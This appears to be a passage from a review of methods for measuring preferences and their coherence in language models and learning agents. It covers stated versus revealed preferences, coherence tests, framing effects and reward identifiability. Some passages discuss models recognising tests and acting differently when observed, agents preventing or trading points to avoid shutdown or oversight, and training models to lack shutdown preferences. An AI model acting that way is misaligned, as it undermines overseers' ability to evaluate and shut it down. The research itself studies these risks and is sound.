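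Preferences may predict some kinds of conduct better than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and which requests they refused, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice and refusals involve choosing between options, much as the original questions did. A tester should therefore say which kind of conduct a measured preference is meant to predict.

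### Stated principles and particular cases

Many studies that compare stated with revealed preferences in language models treat the answers to a second set of questions as conduct. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about general principles, using ten paraphrases of each question, and then gave them concrete cases. The deviation is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle and how often its choices follow it. A model that endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases and follows it in half the cases scores 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT and 0.355 for Gemini.

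The deviations that Gu and colleagues count are of different kinds. GPT agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would swerve a car into one person to spare five pedestrians, but it would not swerve into two people to spare the five. Gu and colleagues count this refusal as a deviation, although someone can accept one death to save five and reject two without contradiction. GPT also said that people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose partners. It then chose the more attractive partner when answering as Peter and the richer one when answering as Kate. Its general answer was about what people do, so it didn't state a preference of its own. The switch between Peter and Kate is still interesting, because GPT justified Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned her sex, which was the only thing the researchers had changed.

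Random variation in a handful of answers also raises the average deviation, because the deviation can't be negative. The averages exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions, though it did choose in the concrete cases. The "revealed" preferences are themselves forced choices about imaginary people. A large deviation therefore shows that general and particular questions get different answers, as Mahajan and colleagues also found, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do.

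Economic games come a little closer to conduct, because each choice has consequences inside the game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that used models' answers to elicitation questions to predict their choices in the last round of several games. The last round makes the fairest comparison because in earlier rounds a player might share money in the hope that its partner will share later. The predictions and the choices differed most consistently in how much money the model itself ended up with. For the partner's payoff and for effects on the environment, the mismatch depended on the game and the model.

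### Rooms with a price

Tagliabue and Dung compared what models said they preferred with a longer stretch of their behaviour. Before building their four rooms, they asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three prompts 100 times each, and wrote the letters for one room from the most common themes, drawing on all three prompts. Claude Opus 4 most often produced the keywords "liminal", "spaces" and "transitional" when invited to talk about anything it liked, but favoured "consciousness", "understanding" and "creativity" when asked what it would most like to talk about or work on. The model responds to the invitation by starting to talk about something and to the question by reporting what it would choose, so a gap between what it says it prefers and what it does may have appeared before the main experiment.

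Each model then spent ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, it explored freely. In the second, it had a budget of 200 coins and, after reading four letters, had to pay to enter rooms: 20 coins for its favourite topics, 10 for coding problems or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the third, the rooms paid the model instead, 2 coins for its favourite topics and 20 for criticism. This is a version of the ramp with only a few steps.

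Tagliabue and Dung found a reliable correlation between stated interests and behaviour, though it was stronger in some models and conditions than in others. This is the most encouraging result among the comparisons with conduct. They argue that when several independent measures agree across many conditions, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing. But these measures aren't fully independent, because the behaviour also consists of a language model reading descriptions and replying in text. A habit of turning to talk of consciousness could produce both the stated interest and the visits to the room. Such a habit may be enough to count as a preference in the thin sense, but it would be much weaker evidence that anything is going well or badly for the model.

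A model that leaves its favourite room for the one that pays 20 coins may have only a weak preference for its favourite topics, or it may have treated collecting coins as the goal of the environment. The instruction to maximise points complicated Keeling and colleagues' pain game in the same way.

### What a gap between words and conduct can mean

Suppose a model's answers favour coding problems over repetitive tasks, but it then spends most of its session on repetitive tasks. Either measurement could be wrong, because both depend on assumptions, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that the stated preference was false.

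| Possible explanation | A check |
|---|---|
| The model reported its preference inaccurately | Ask it to predict its choices, and compare |
| It said what it thought the tester wanted to hear | Give the question an opposite slant |
| The words and the behaviour concerned different options | Describe in the question exactly what the room contains |
| It followed what it took to be the rules of the task | State that no score or goal applies |
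| Training blocks one of the responses | Look for refusals and stock replies |
| The preference changed during the session | Ask again afterwards |

Each check is another measurement and can fail in its own way. Hung's results are a reason for caution about the first check in particular. The models' predictions of their forced choices matched those choices almost perfectly, yet neither the predictions nor the choices were very informative about the ramps. A model can accurately predict its answer to a question even when that answer doesn't indicate what it will do elsewhere.

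Tagliabue and Dung add that disagreement between measures should count for less than agreement. They argue that if a model can fare well or badly, measures that converge are credible evidence about how it is faring, while measures that conflict may only mean that one of them doesn't work on language models. They list ways the behavioural measures could go wrong, including a model's tendency to please people and the developer's built-in safeguards. In their questionnaire study, most of the commercial models they tried refused between 80 and 100 per cent of the time, which they attribute to training against describing AI systems in emotional terms. Such refusals are weak evidence about preferences either way.

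A model may also recognise that it is being tested. A hallway with four rooms and priced doors looks like an experiment, and so does a string of questions about shutdown. If the model recognises only the questions as a test, it may give answers its developers would approve of and then behave differently in the task. If it recognises only the task as a test, its answers may be better evidence of its preferences than its behaviour. A tester can vary how much the setting looks like ordinary work and see whether the gap between answers and behaviour changes.

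A model's suspicion that it is being tested can hide a gap between what it says it prefers and what it does, as well as create one. A model that recognises both a questionnaire and a staged task as tests could give matching results in each and behave differently in ordinary use, where nobody has arranged two options for it to choose between. Agreement between the questionnaire and the task is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and records of what the model does for its users.

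## Testing for incoherence without blaming the agent for the test

When two instruments disagree, either may be wrong, so a tester can instead look for contradictions within the results of one. If an agent takes A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of utilities can reproduce all three choices, so the tester can call them incoherent without assuming anything about what the agent ought to want. But a badly designed test can produce such contradictions by itself, and an agent's choices can be coherent but reflect something the tester did not mean to measure.

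### Four tests of coherence

Testers usually check some or all of the following:

- whether the choices are transitive
- whether the agent chooses the same way when it faces the same pair again
- whether an agent that takes A over B also takes an improved version of A over B
- whether utilities fitted to some of the choices predict the rest

An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, an agent that picks each of two options half the time is inconsistent when the choice is repeated, but equal utilities describe its behavior perfectly.

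If a language model answers with a single token, a utility scale automatically fits its choices for any one pair of options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that such a model picks its token by exactly the logistic choice rule, with its raw scores for the labels "A" and "B" as utilities. This is true whether the scores depend on the outcomes or on the letters, so the fit is informative only if an option keeps the same utility in other pairs and other presentations. In that paper's tests of economic choices, models could be coherent about the economic content and still react to irrelevant features of the menu.

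### What else produces contradictions

Random error is the most common cause of apparent incoherence. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) notes that a person who is almost indifferent may answer the same question differently at different times. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1.5 and 1 to an agent that chooses by the logistic formula. It chooses A over B 62 per cent of the time, B over C 62 per cent of the time, and A over C 73 per cent of the time. If the tester runs each pair once, the three choices form a cycle 21 per cent of the time, nearly as often as if the agent chose at random (25 per cent). With 25 runs per pair, the majority choices form a cycle less than 2 per cent of the time.

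Repetition does not remove the other common causes, because they can push the choices in the same direction every time.

| Cause | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The presentation differs between pairs | The fruit is brightly lit in one pair and in shadow in another | Show each option the same way in every pair |
| Earlier questions change the agent's beliefs | The agent finds an empty room behind a red door and avoids red doors afterwards | Clear the agent's memory or start a new conversation before each choice |
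| The agent's own state changes | A robot takes the charger over the fruit only when its battery is low | Restore the same state before each choice |

If the tester wants to study the robot at several battery levels, it makes sense to fit a separate ranking for each level. But the tester should decide which states matter before looking at the results, to avoid explaining away every contradiction.

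### A cycle made by the presentation

Suppose A, B and C are again worth 2, 1.5 and 1, but now the agent makes no random errors. A favourable presentation, such as brighter lighting, adds 1.2 to the agent's evaluation of an option. The tester uses plain presentations except in the last pair, where C happens to be well lit.

| Pair | Presentation | Evaluations | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both plain | 2 and 1.5 | A |
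| B and C | Both plain | 1.5 and 1 | B |
| A and C | Only C favoured | 2 and 2.2 | C |

The agent's choices form a cycle, and repeating the three pairs will only confirm it. If the tester shows all the options plainly, or lights them equally well, the agent takes A over C instead of C over A, and the cycle disappears.

The cycle also disappears if the tester favours C in every pair. The agent's ranking is then C, A, B, which is consistent even though C is worth the least. Holding the presentation fixed removes the false cycle but can leave a false ranking. The tester can detect this by running the full set of pairs under several presentations and comparing the rankings.

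It is still fair to call an agent incoherent if the preference cycle persists when the presentation, memory and state are the same for every pair of options, and occurs too often to be random error. The contradiction then lies in how the agent compares the options.

A different kind of incoherence remains if the agent recognises C under both presentations and the lighting tells it nothing about C's quality, yet its choice between A and C still reverses. Its ranking is consistent within each presentation, but the two rankings conflict. As McKenzie and colleagues argue, this isn't always irrational, but it can be expensive. Suppose the agent owns A and a trader offers it C under good lighting. It should pay up to 0.2 to swap. In plain light C is worth only 1 to it, so it will then pay up to 0.5 to swap C for B, and another 0.5 to swap B for A. It ends up with A again and has paid up to 1.2,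 the amount the lighting added to C's value. The trader can repeat this as long as it controls the presentation and the agent doesn't anticipate the later swaps.

### A perfect ranking of the wrong thing

Suppose an agent always goes to the brightest object in view. The tester offers it a melon, a berry and a nut, and in these pictures the melon is the brightest and the nut the darkest. Its choices are transitive because brightness is a single number, and it makes the same choices every time. If the tester replaces the melon with a riper one that is just as bright, the agent still takes it over the berry. Utilities fitted to its choices between some pairs of objects predict its choices between all the other pairs. The agent passes every consistency test, and the tester concludes that it likes melons best.

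Coherence tests can't catch this error, because they only compare the agent's choices with one another. To catch it, the tester has to dim the melon and light up the nut, after which the agent prefers the nut. Offering the two melons together would also help. An agent that cares about melons should usually take the riper one, while this agent has no reason to prefer either. The same doubt applies to the maze agents whose scores predicted 89.73 per cent of held-out choices, and to a language model that always prefers the outcome with the longer description.

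### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Claims that language models have coherent values mostly depend on a fixed list of outcomes, as in Mazeika and colleagues' study. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that fitting utilities to such a list is too easy, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved A to B.

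Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each of 146 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues by varying one property, such as the quality of a generator. Each original outcome became the middle tier of a seven-tier ladder. Human reviewers sent 35 of the ladders back for revision.

To make sure an agent wouldn't fail because of a faulty ladder, Ajayi and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 audit the ladders in three ways. It compared every pair of tiers in both orders and had to agree with the intended ranking at least 95 per cent of the time. It made the best case for and against each step being a clean improvement, and ladders with at least four strongly suspect steps failed. Finally, it had to put the seven shuffled tiers in exactly the intended order. One hundred ladders passed all three checks.

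In the main test, each model chose between each tier and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, ten times in each order. The seven win rates for one ladder against one unrelated outcome form a curve. The curve passes if the win rate never falls from one tier to the next. The table shows some of the 16 model configurations and how often a statistical test found that the win rate followed the tiers.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
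|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | 87.4% |
| Average of all 16 | 59.5% | 77.2% |

When the models compared two tiers of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. The tiers also helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back. For a random pair of held-back trials, one in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the fitted formula gave the first a higher probability about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when the tier labels were shuffled.

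Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are. They also find that coherence doesn't rise steadily with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models they tested both ways, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

#### What the pass rate leaves out

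The results are good evidence that no set of fixed utilities describes these models exactly. But the pass rate exaggerates the failures, because a single dip anywhere in six steps fails the whole curve. If steps failed independently, a 59.5 per cent pass rate would mean that about 92 per cent of individual steps went the right way.

The pass rate is also a poor way to rank models, because a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the unrelated outcome, whatever the tier, would score 100 per cent. Some flat curves are reasonable, since no improvement to a generator should make a model prefer it to a cure for cancer. But Opus 4.6 had both the highest pass rate (80.1 per cent) and the fewest significant trends (58.0 per cent of curves). At least 22 per cent of its curves therefore passed without a significant trend, so part of its lead may come from ignoring the tiers more often. GPT-5.4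 Nano's choices followed the tiers much more often, which gave it more chances to fail.

GLM-4.5 base has a different disadvantage because Ajayi and colleagues scored it by its probabilities instead of counting its answers. Probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so a curve that would have passed with a tie fails if it dips even slightly. A never-falling curve fitted this model's results about as well as any other model's (R² = 0.964). Seven win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times.

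Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring tiers may be too similar for models to tell apart. The 97.3 per cent figure only partly rules this out, because it covers all 21 pairs of tiers in a ladder and only six of those are neighbours. If every error involved neighbours, the models would have picked the better tier in neighbouring pairs about 91 per cent of the time, which is close to the rate for individual steps in the main test.

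The comparisons between topics are also weak. Ajayi and colleagues report low coherence on religion and personal freedom and argue that generic imprecision can't explain why the failures cluster there. But only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom remained after the audit, so a few badly worded tiers could produce the whole difference.

Each comparison may trigger a different response to framing. To test this, a tester could write every tier in several ways and average the results. If most dips disappeared, particular wordings would be to blame. Any dips that remained would be much better evidence of incoherent values.

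### A study that found few trade-offs

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) reached an even more negative conclusion in *Beyond Mimicry*. They adapted Keeling and colleagues' points game, in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and should maximise its score. In five versions, picking 3 brought reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, picking 2 brought free time. They tested eight models on all six versions, for 48 combinations of model and version, and ran each prompt 50 times at each intensity.

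A combination counted as coherent if the choices changed substantially with intensity and always in the same direction. Only five of the 48 combinations (10.4 per cent) met this standard. The choices changed gradually in one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities, and switched suddenly in the other four. Another 17 combinations showed what Mikaelson and colleagues call weak trade-offs, and 26 (54.2 per cent) showed none.

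"None" mostly means that the model gave the same answer throughout. In 14 of the 26 combinations, the choice rate was identical at every intensity, and in 23 it varied by no more than 10 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro never changed its choices in any category. As in the pain game, a model that always takes the points may be obeying the instruction to maximise them. The 54.2 per cent therefore measures insensitivity rather than incoherence, since the model's choices are consistent either way.

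The label "weak" is misleading too. GPT-4o's choices about restricted capabilities varied by 90 percentage points, but they counted as weak because they didn't move steadily in one direction. Random error can easily cause that. Suppose a model's true rate of taking the points fell evenly from 95 per cent at intensity 0 to 5 per cent at intensity 10. With 50 answers per level, the measured rate would rise from one level to the next at least once in about three runs out of four, so the model would usually fail the test despite its smooth trade-off. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Fitting a curve with error bars would be fairer than failing a model for a single reversal.

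The prompt for restricted capabilities described its scale as running from "no shutdown time" to "the longest shutdown imaginable", wording apparently copied from the shutdown prompt. The study's only gradual trade-off came from this category, so Gemini may have been responding partly to the prospect of shutdown.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested one alternative explanation based on beliefs. A model might give up points now to earn more in later rounds, so they told the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which counts against that explanation. GPT-4o, however, began giving up points to avoid oversight at an intensity of 3.8 instead of 7.3, although oversight shouldn't matter more in a final round. This version had only ten answers per level, so small changes mean little.

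#### How both findings can be true

These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' claim that large models have coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether choices among many outcomes follow one ranking, while Mikaelson and colleagues measured whether one outcome, made more intense, eventually outweighs a point or two in a game. A model could rank all 500 outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study without a single cycle and still never give up a point. Hung's comparison supports this possibility, since the forced choice and the number ramp gave almost unrelated rankings of the same outcomes.

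The subject of the questions may also matter. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) treats Mikaelson and colleagues' work as a study of stated preferences and instead measures revealed ones in 20 models from ten providers. All 20 had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. Language models routinely do such tasks, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues could not carry out a shutdown or grant free time. Models may well have orderly preferences about work and much less orderly responses to hypothetical threats.

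### Reading coherence from the policy

With a small reinforcement learner, a tester can examine the whole policy instead of offering pairs of objects. Checking whether the policy is optimal for some reward function isn't enough, because the tester can always construct such a function by rewarding whatever the policy does.

The test is harder to pass if it allows rewards only at the end of a journey. Suppose an agent in room A moves to room B when it could have stayed, and an agent with the same policy in room B moves back to A. If the agent is heading for a distant goal, the first move implies that B is the better place to be and the second implies that A is, so no distant goal explains both. But a guard who is paid for each visit to a room has a good reason to walk back and forth, so the moves show incoherence only if the test rules out rewards along the way.

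A group of researchers tried a statistical approach in 2024. They defined the coherence of a policy π as how much more likely it is to come from training on a randomly chosen reward than from picking a random action for every state:

coherence(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions)

These probabilities are hard to calculate directly, so the researchers generated equal numbers of policies both ways and trained a classifier to predict which way each was generated. If the classifier assigns probability q to a policy having come from training on a reward, then by Bayes' rule the policy's coherence is q / (1 − q). For example, q = 0.8 gives a coherence of 4.

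In artificial environments with ten states, the best clue was how many states the policy stayed in. The researchers then used a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger. They compared 50 policies trained with rewards only at the end of an episode with 50 trained with random rewards on every move, on the theory that a coherent agent pursues a few final goals. The classifiers learned to separate the two groups. They also rated normally trained taxi policies as more coherent than copies with 70 to 80 actions changed so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

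That agrees with common sense, which was also the only standard the researchers had for checking the results. They needed several attempts to get classifiers that worked, and tested new policies only on the successful ones. The ratings also began to fall for taxi policies trained for more than about 10,000 episodes. More training seems unlikely to make a taxi policy less coherent, so the classifiers may have partly learned to recognise how long or by what method a policy had trained. The approach failed in a pole-balancing game because the exact same state almost never comes up twice. This problem would be much worse for language models.

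These measures also don't detect framing effects. The taxi policy receives a numbered state, so each situation has only one presentation. An agent that works from pictures might turn left when shown one picture of a room and right when shown another, and the tester would have to decide which action to enter for that room. The agent that always goes to the brightest object would probably look very coherent, because it consistently heads for a few targets.

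### When the agent has no preference

Choices can also fail to fit one utility scale because the agent has no preference between some of the options, like a person who can't put an exact price on a hat. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes deliberately creating this lack of preference in an AI system so that it doesn't care when someone shuts it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that, under Thornley's assumptions, an agent with a preference between being shut down and staying on will act on it, and that many agents could plausibly do more good by staying on, so they would try to prevent shutdown.

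*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition is stricter than the logistic model, in which choosing X 73 per cent of the time indicates a preference.

An agent that chooses randomly between two options may be indifferent or may lack a preference. To find out which, the tester improves one option slightly. Let X be an early shutdown with two coins collected, Y a late shutdown with three, and X+ an early shutdown with slightly more than two. As with the hat, an indifferent agent should choose X+ over Y, while an agent that lacks a preference may still choose randomly. The table gives the share of choices that go to the first option named, averaged over both orders of presentation.

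| Agent | X or Y | X+ or X | X+ or Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between X and Y | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Lacks a preference between X and Y | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Values X and Y equally, with random error | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Always takes whichever option comes first | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A tester who skips the middle comparison, between X and the improved X+, could easily mistake an agent that ignores the options for one that lacks a preference. If the agent doesn't choose X+ over X, it either didn't notice the improvement or doesn't care about it.

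Random error can still mislead the tester, because X+ and X are so alike that the agent may find them easier to compare than X+ and Y. An agent with one noisy utility scale might then choose X+ over X nearly every time but over Y only slightly more than half the time. To check for this, the tester can keep adding coins to X+. If the agent has a noisy scale, it should choose X+ over Y steadily more often as the coins are added. Thornley's proposal requires the choice between X+ and Y to stay random however many coins the tester adds.

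A presentation effect can produce the same results as a missing preference. Suppose a language model picks the better option when the shutdown times are the same and the first option listed when they differ. Averaged over both orders, it picks the better option 100 per cent of the time when the times are the same and each option 50 per cent of the time when they differ. The tester can distinguish this from a missing preference by repeating the question in one order. A model that lacks a preference still chooses at random, while this one gives the same answer every time. The difference matters because whoever writes the list would control when this model shuts down.

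*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a follow-up to the gridworld experiments, had a problem of this kind. Its October 2026 update reports that the order of the options had partly driven some of the earlier results with language models. The update reruns the experiments with larger models, randomises the order and lets the models reason before answering.

The training method discourages the agent from repeating its choices. The agent plays many runs that it can't tell apart, and the reward for a run is smaller if the agent has often chosen the same shutdown time before. With a discount of 0.9 and two possible times, an agent that has already chosen the early shutdown twice gets 0.9 times the normal reward for choosing it again and 1.11 times for choosing the late one. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing at random.

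They measure randomness by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of choices for each time. With two times, an even split scores 1 and a fixed choice scores 0. After training, four language models scored between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with 0.06 or less for models given ordinary training. For a given shutdown time, the four models still almost always picked the better work. Each prompt was answered eight times, and a fair coin tossed eight times would average only 0.90, so the best model scored close to what a fair coin would. Four of the eight answers were given with the options in one order and four with the order reversed, so a tester should also calculate the entropy within each order to rule out a position effect.

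Another experiment tested whether the models would accept lower scores to change when they were likely to be shut down. In one example, a model writing a legal brief has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75 per cent, but the effort this takes lowers the scores to 1 and 7. Its expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, although its work is worse at either shutdown time. A model that lacks a preference about timing should refuse. Compared with ordinary training, the new method reduced the share of answers accepting such trades by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when there was less to gain. The models had never trained on choices between gambles, so this is better evidence that they lack the preference than random answers in the format they had practised.

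## What the evidence can and cannot identify

Better controls can remove position bias, careless wording and most random error. But even a tester who knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation could not answer some questions about its preferences, because different preferences can produce the same behavior.

### Two rewards, one robot

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much different kinds of evidence reveal about a reward function. The best-known gap is called potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, using zero for states in which the episode has ended. Then add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

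γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this change never affects which policies are optimal.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall, where it can eat a berry worth 2 or walk to a storeroom. In the storeroom it can eat a melon worth 4 or walk back. Eating either one ends the episode, so the three states are the hall, the storeroom and the end. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for the storeroom and 0 elsewhere.

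| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the berry in the hall | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Walk from the hall to the storeroom | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Eat the melon in the storeroom | 4 | −10 | −6 |
| Walk back to the hall | 0 | −10 | −10 |

With the original rewards, going for the melon is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. With the new rewards, it is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−6), which is also 3.6. The berry is worth 2 in both cases, so the robot goes for the melon either way. Along any route, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every route. But a tester who read the new rewards as a list of what the robot likes would conclude that it strongly likes storerooms and strongly dislikes melons.

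The robot's mistakes don't show which of the two sets of rewards it has. If it chooses by the logistic formula, it heads for the storeroom 83 per cent of the time under both. Its mistakes do show the scale of the rewards, provided the tester knows how random the robot is. Doubling the original rewards would raise the rate to 96 per cent, but it wouldn't change the behaviour of a robot that never erred. For the same reason, Skalse and colleagues find that a judge's noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. They warn that this depends on unlimited data and on noise of exactly the assumed form.

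A human judge who compared single steps might be able to tell the two sets of rewards apart, because eating the melon earns more than eating the berry under the original rewards and less under the new ones. This works only if the judge compares the clips by their total reward. A judge who compares them by regret, as some of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' participants learned to do, would favour the melon under both sets, because eating it gives up no reward and eating the berry gives up 1.6.

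This ambiguity doesn't affect a tester who only wants to rank complete courses of action from the hall, since both sets of rewards rank them identically. It can matter when the environment changes. Suppose a lever delivers a melon or a berry with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for the melon and 2 for the berry average 3, as do rewards of −4 and 10. An agent with either set would pull the lever rather than take a nut worth 2.5. If someone then rebuilds the lever so that it always delivers a melon, an agent that values the melon at 4 keeps pulling it, while one that values the melon at −4 takes the nut.

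Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit one environment perfectly and still give actions any value in a second environment where they have different results. Their proof assumes that rewards depend on both the action and where it leads. Testing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible reward functions.

### The agent that always does the opposite

So far the robot has been trying to collect reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. An observer sees only π, and every reward function is compatible with it, because some planner will always turn that function into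 the observed policy. All of these descriptions fit the robot that eats the melon:

- It wants R and does whatever gets the most of it.
- It wants −R, under which melons are worse than berries, and always does whatever is worst by its own standard.
- It wants nothing and simply makes these moves.
- It gets a reward of 1 for each move it in fact makes and 0 for any other, and it takes the best immediate reward.

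Observing the robot further can't show which of the four descriptions is right, since they all predict the same moves. Someone who tried to help the robot by maximising the wrong reward function could do it serious harm.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest description doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning the first description into the second takes two minus signs, so their programs are almost equally long. The programs for the third and fourth need little more than a copy of the policy. No correct description can have a much shorter program than that, because each contains enough information to compute the policy.

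They also argue that the sensible description of a person is longer than the silly ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's wants and biases would have to specify how strong that effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part is a conjecture, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest. But the problem of the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even for a simple robot, simplicity gives no good reason to choose R over −R.

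Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People make these assumptions about one another all the time and often agree, but not always. Presentation affects these judgements too. In one study, the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

The tester of a learned agent often has evidence besides its behavior, such as how it was trained. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, so it is unlikely to produce an agent that wants the opposite of its reward and reliably acts against what it wants. This is a good reason to set −R aside, but it doesn't identify the agent's goal, as the agent that ran past the coin showed. The thin definition of preference used for most of these tests also rules out −R, because it counts whatever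 an agent tends to pick as what it prefers. But the definition doesn't settle what the agent prefers when its choice changes with the presentation.

### Bias, or part of what the agent values

Suppose an agent evaluates red fruit at 10, blue fruit at 4 and nuts at 6.5. Controls have shown that the colour carries no information and that the agent recognises the fruit both times, so only the evaluation differs. One can write it as

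V(f(w)) = U(w) + b(f, w)

where U is what the option is worth to the agent and b is a bias due to the presentation. Only the sum affects the agent's choices, so a tester can move any amount from one term to the other.

| Account | Worth of fruit | Bias when red | Bias when blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue makes the agent undervalue fruit | 10 | 0 | −6 |
| Red makes it overvalue fruit | 4 | +6 | 0 |
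| Both colours distort | 7 | +3 | −3 |
| The agent cares about colour | 10 if red, 4 if blue | 0 | 0 |

All four accounts predict that the agent will take red fruit over nuts and nuts over blue fruit, but they differ on what would be good for it. The first implies that someone who wants to satisfy the agent's preferences should give it blue fruit even though it reaches for the nuts, while the last implies that they should let it have the nuts.

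A tester who averages over presentations has adopted the third account, perhaps without noticing. This is reasonable for the order of two options, because there are only two orders and no reason to favour either. Colours and wordings can't be listed completely, so the average depends on which ones the tester includes. For example, adding a second shade of blue that also scores 4 lowers the average for fruit from 7 to 6, which puts fruit below nuts.

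A framing effect can always be explained by saying that the agent sees the differently framed options as different objects, and sometimes that explanation is right. In an essay on revealed preference, Rubinstein and Salant point out that the objects of choice need not be objective, since one person may think of a red triangle as a triangle and another as a red object. The maze agents that disagreed about the yellow gem may have differed in a similar way. A tester who calls colour a bias therefore has to defend the claim that colour shouldn't matter to this agent.

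### Choice with frames

Economists have worked out what a tester can recover without first separating U from b. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write each choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. They define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. The notation doesn't determine which information is irrelevant. For example, a matchmaker who picks a man from A for a woman f rightly picks different men for different women, because each pairing is a different outcome.

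A tester who records an agent's choices but not the frames can lose much of the information about what it prefers. Suppose an agent likes melons best, then berries, then nuts, but notices nuts first, then melons, then berries. The frame is the number of options it has time to consider. Offered a nut and a melon, it takes the nut if it has time to consider only one option and the melon if it has time for both. A tester who didn't record the time would know only that the agent sometimes picks the nut and sometimes the melon, and that it never picks a berry when a melon is available.

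If the two orders are exchanged, so that the agent likes nuts best and notices melons first, the unlabelled choices are exactly the same. Salant and Rubinstein show that in such cases the attention order and the preference order play the same role in a ranking fitted to the choices, although only one of them expresses what the agent likes. If the tester records the time limit, they can learn what the agent notices first from its choices between pairs with time for one option, and what it prefers from those with time for two. The tester still has to know that the time limit affects attention rather than taste.

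In another of their examples, someone picks the best option when in a good mood and the worst when in a bad one. Given all three options, they never pick the middle one, but when it is paired with either of the others, they sometimes do. No single ranking explains these choices, but they are easy to explain if the person's moods are recorded.

#### A rule that never overrules a choice

When choices conflict across frames, *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) ranks x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions this ranking contains no cycles, and no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the approach is attractive because it needs no unverifiable assumptions about the agent's underlying objectives.

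In the fruit example, the rule ranks neither fruit nor nuts above the other. If the agent values a melon at 12 in good light and 8 in bad light, the melon ranks above nuts because the agent values it more than nuts in either light. It doesn't rank above fruit, since the agent values red fruit at 10, more than a melon in bad light.

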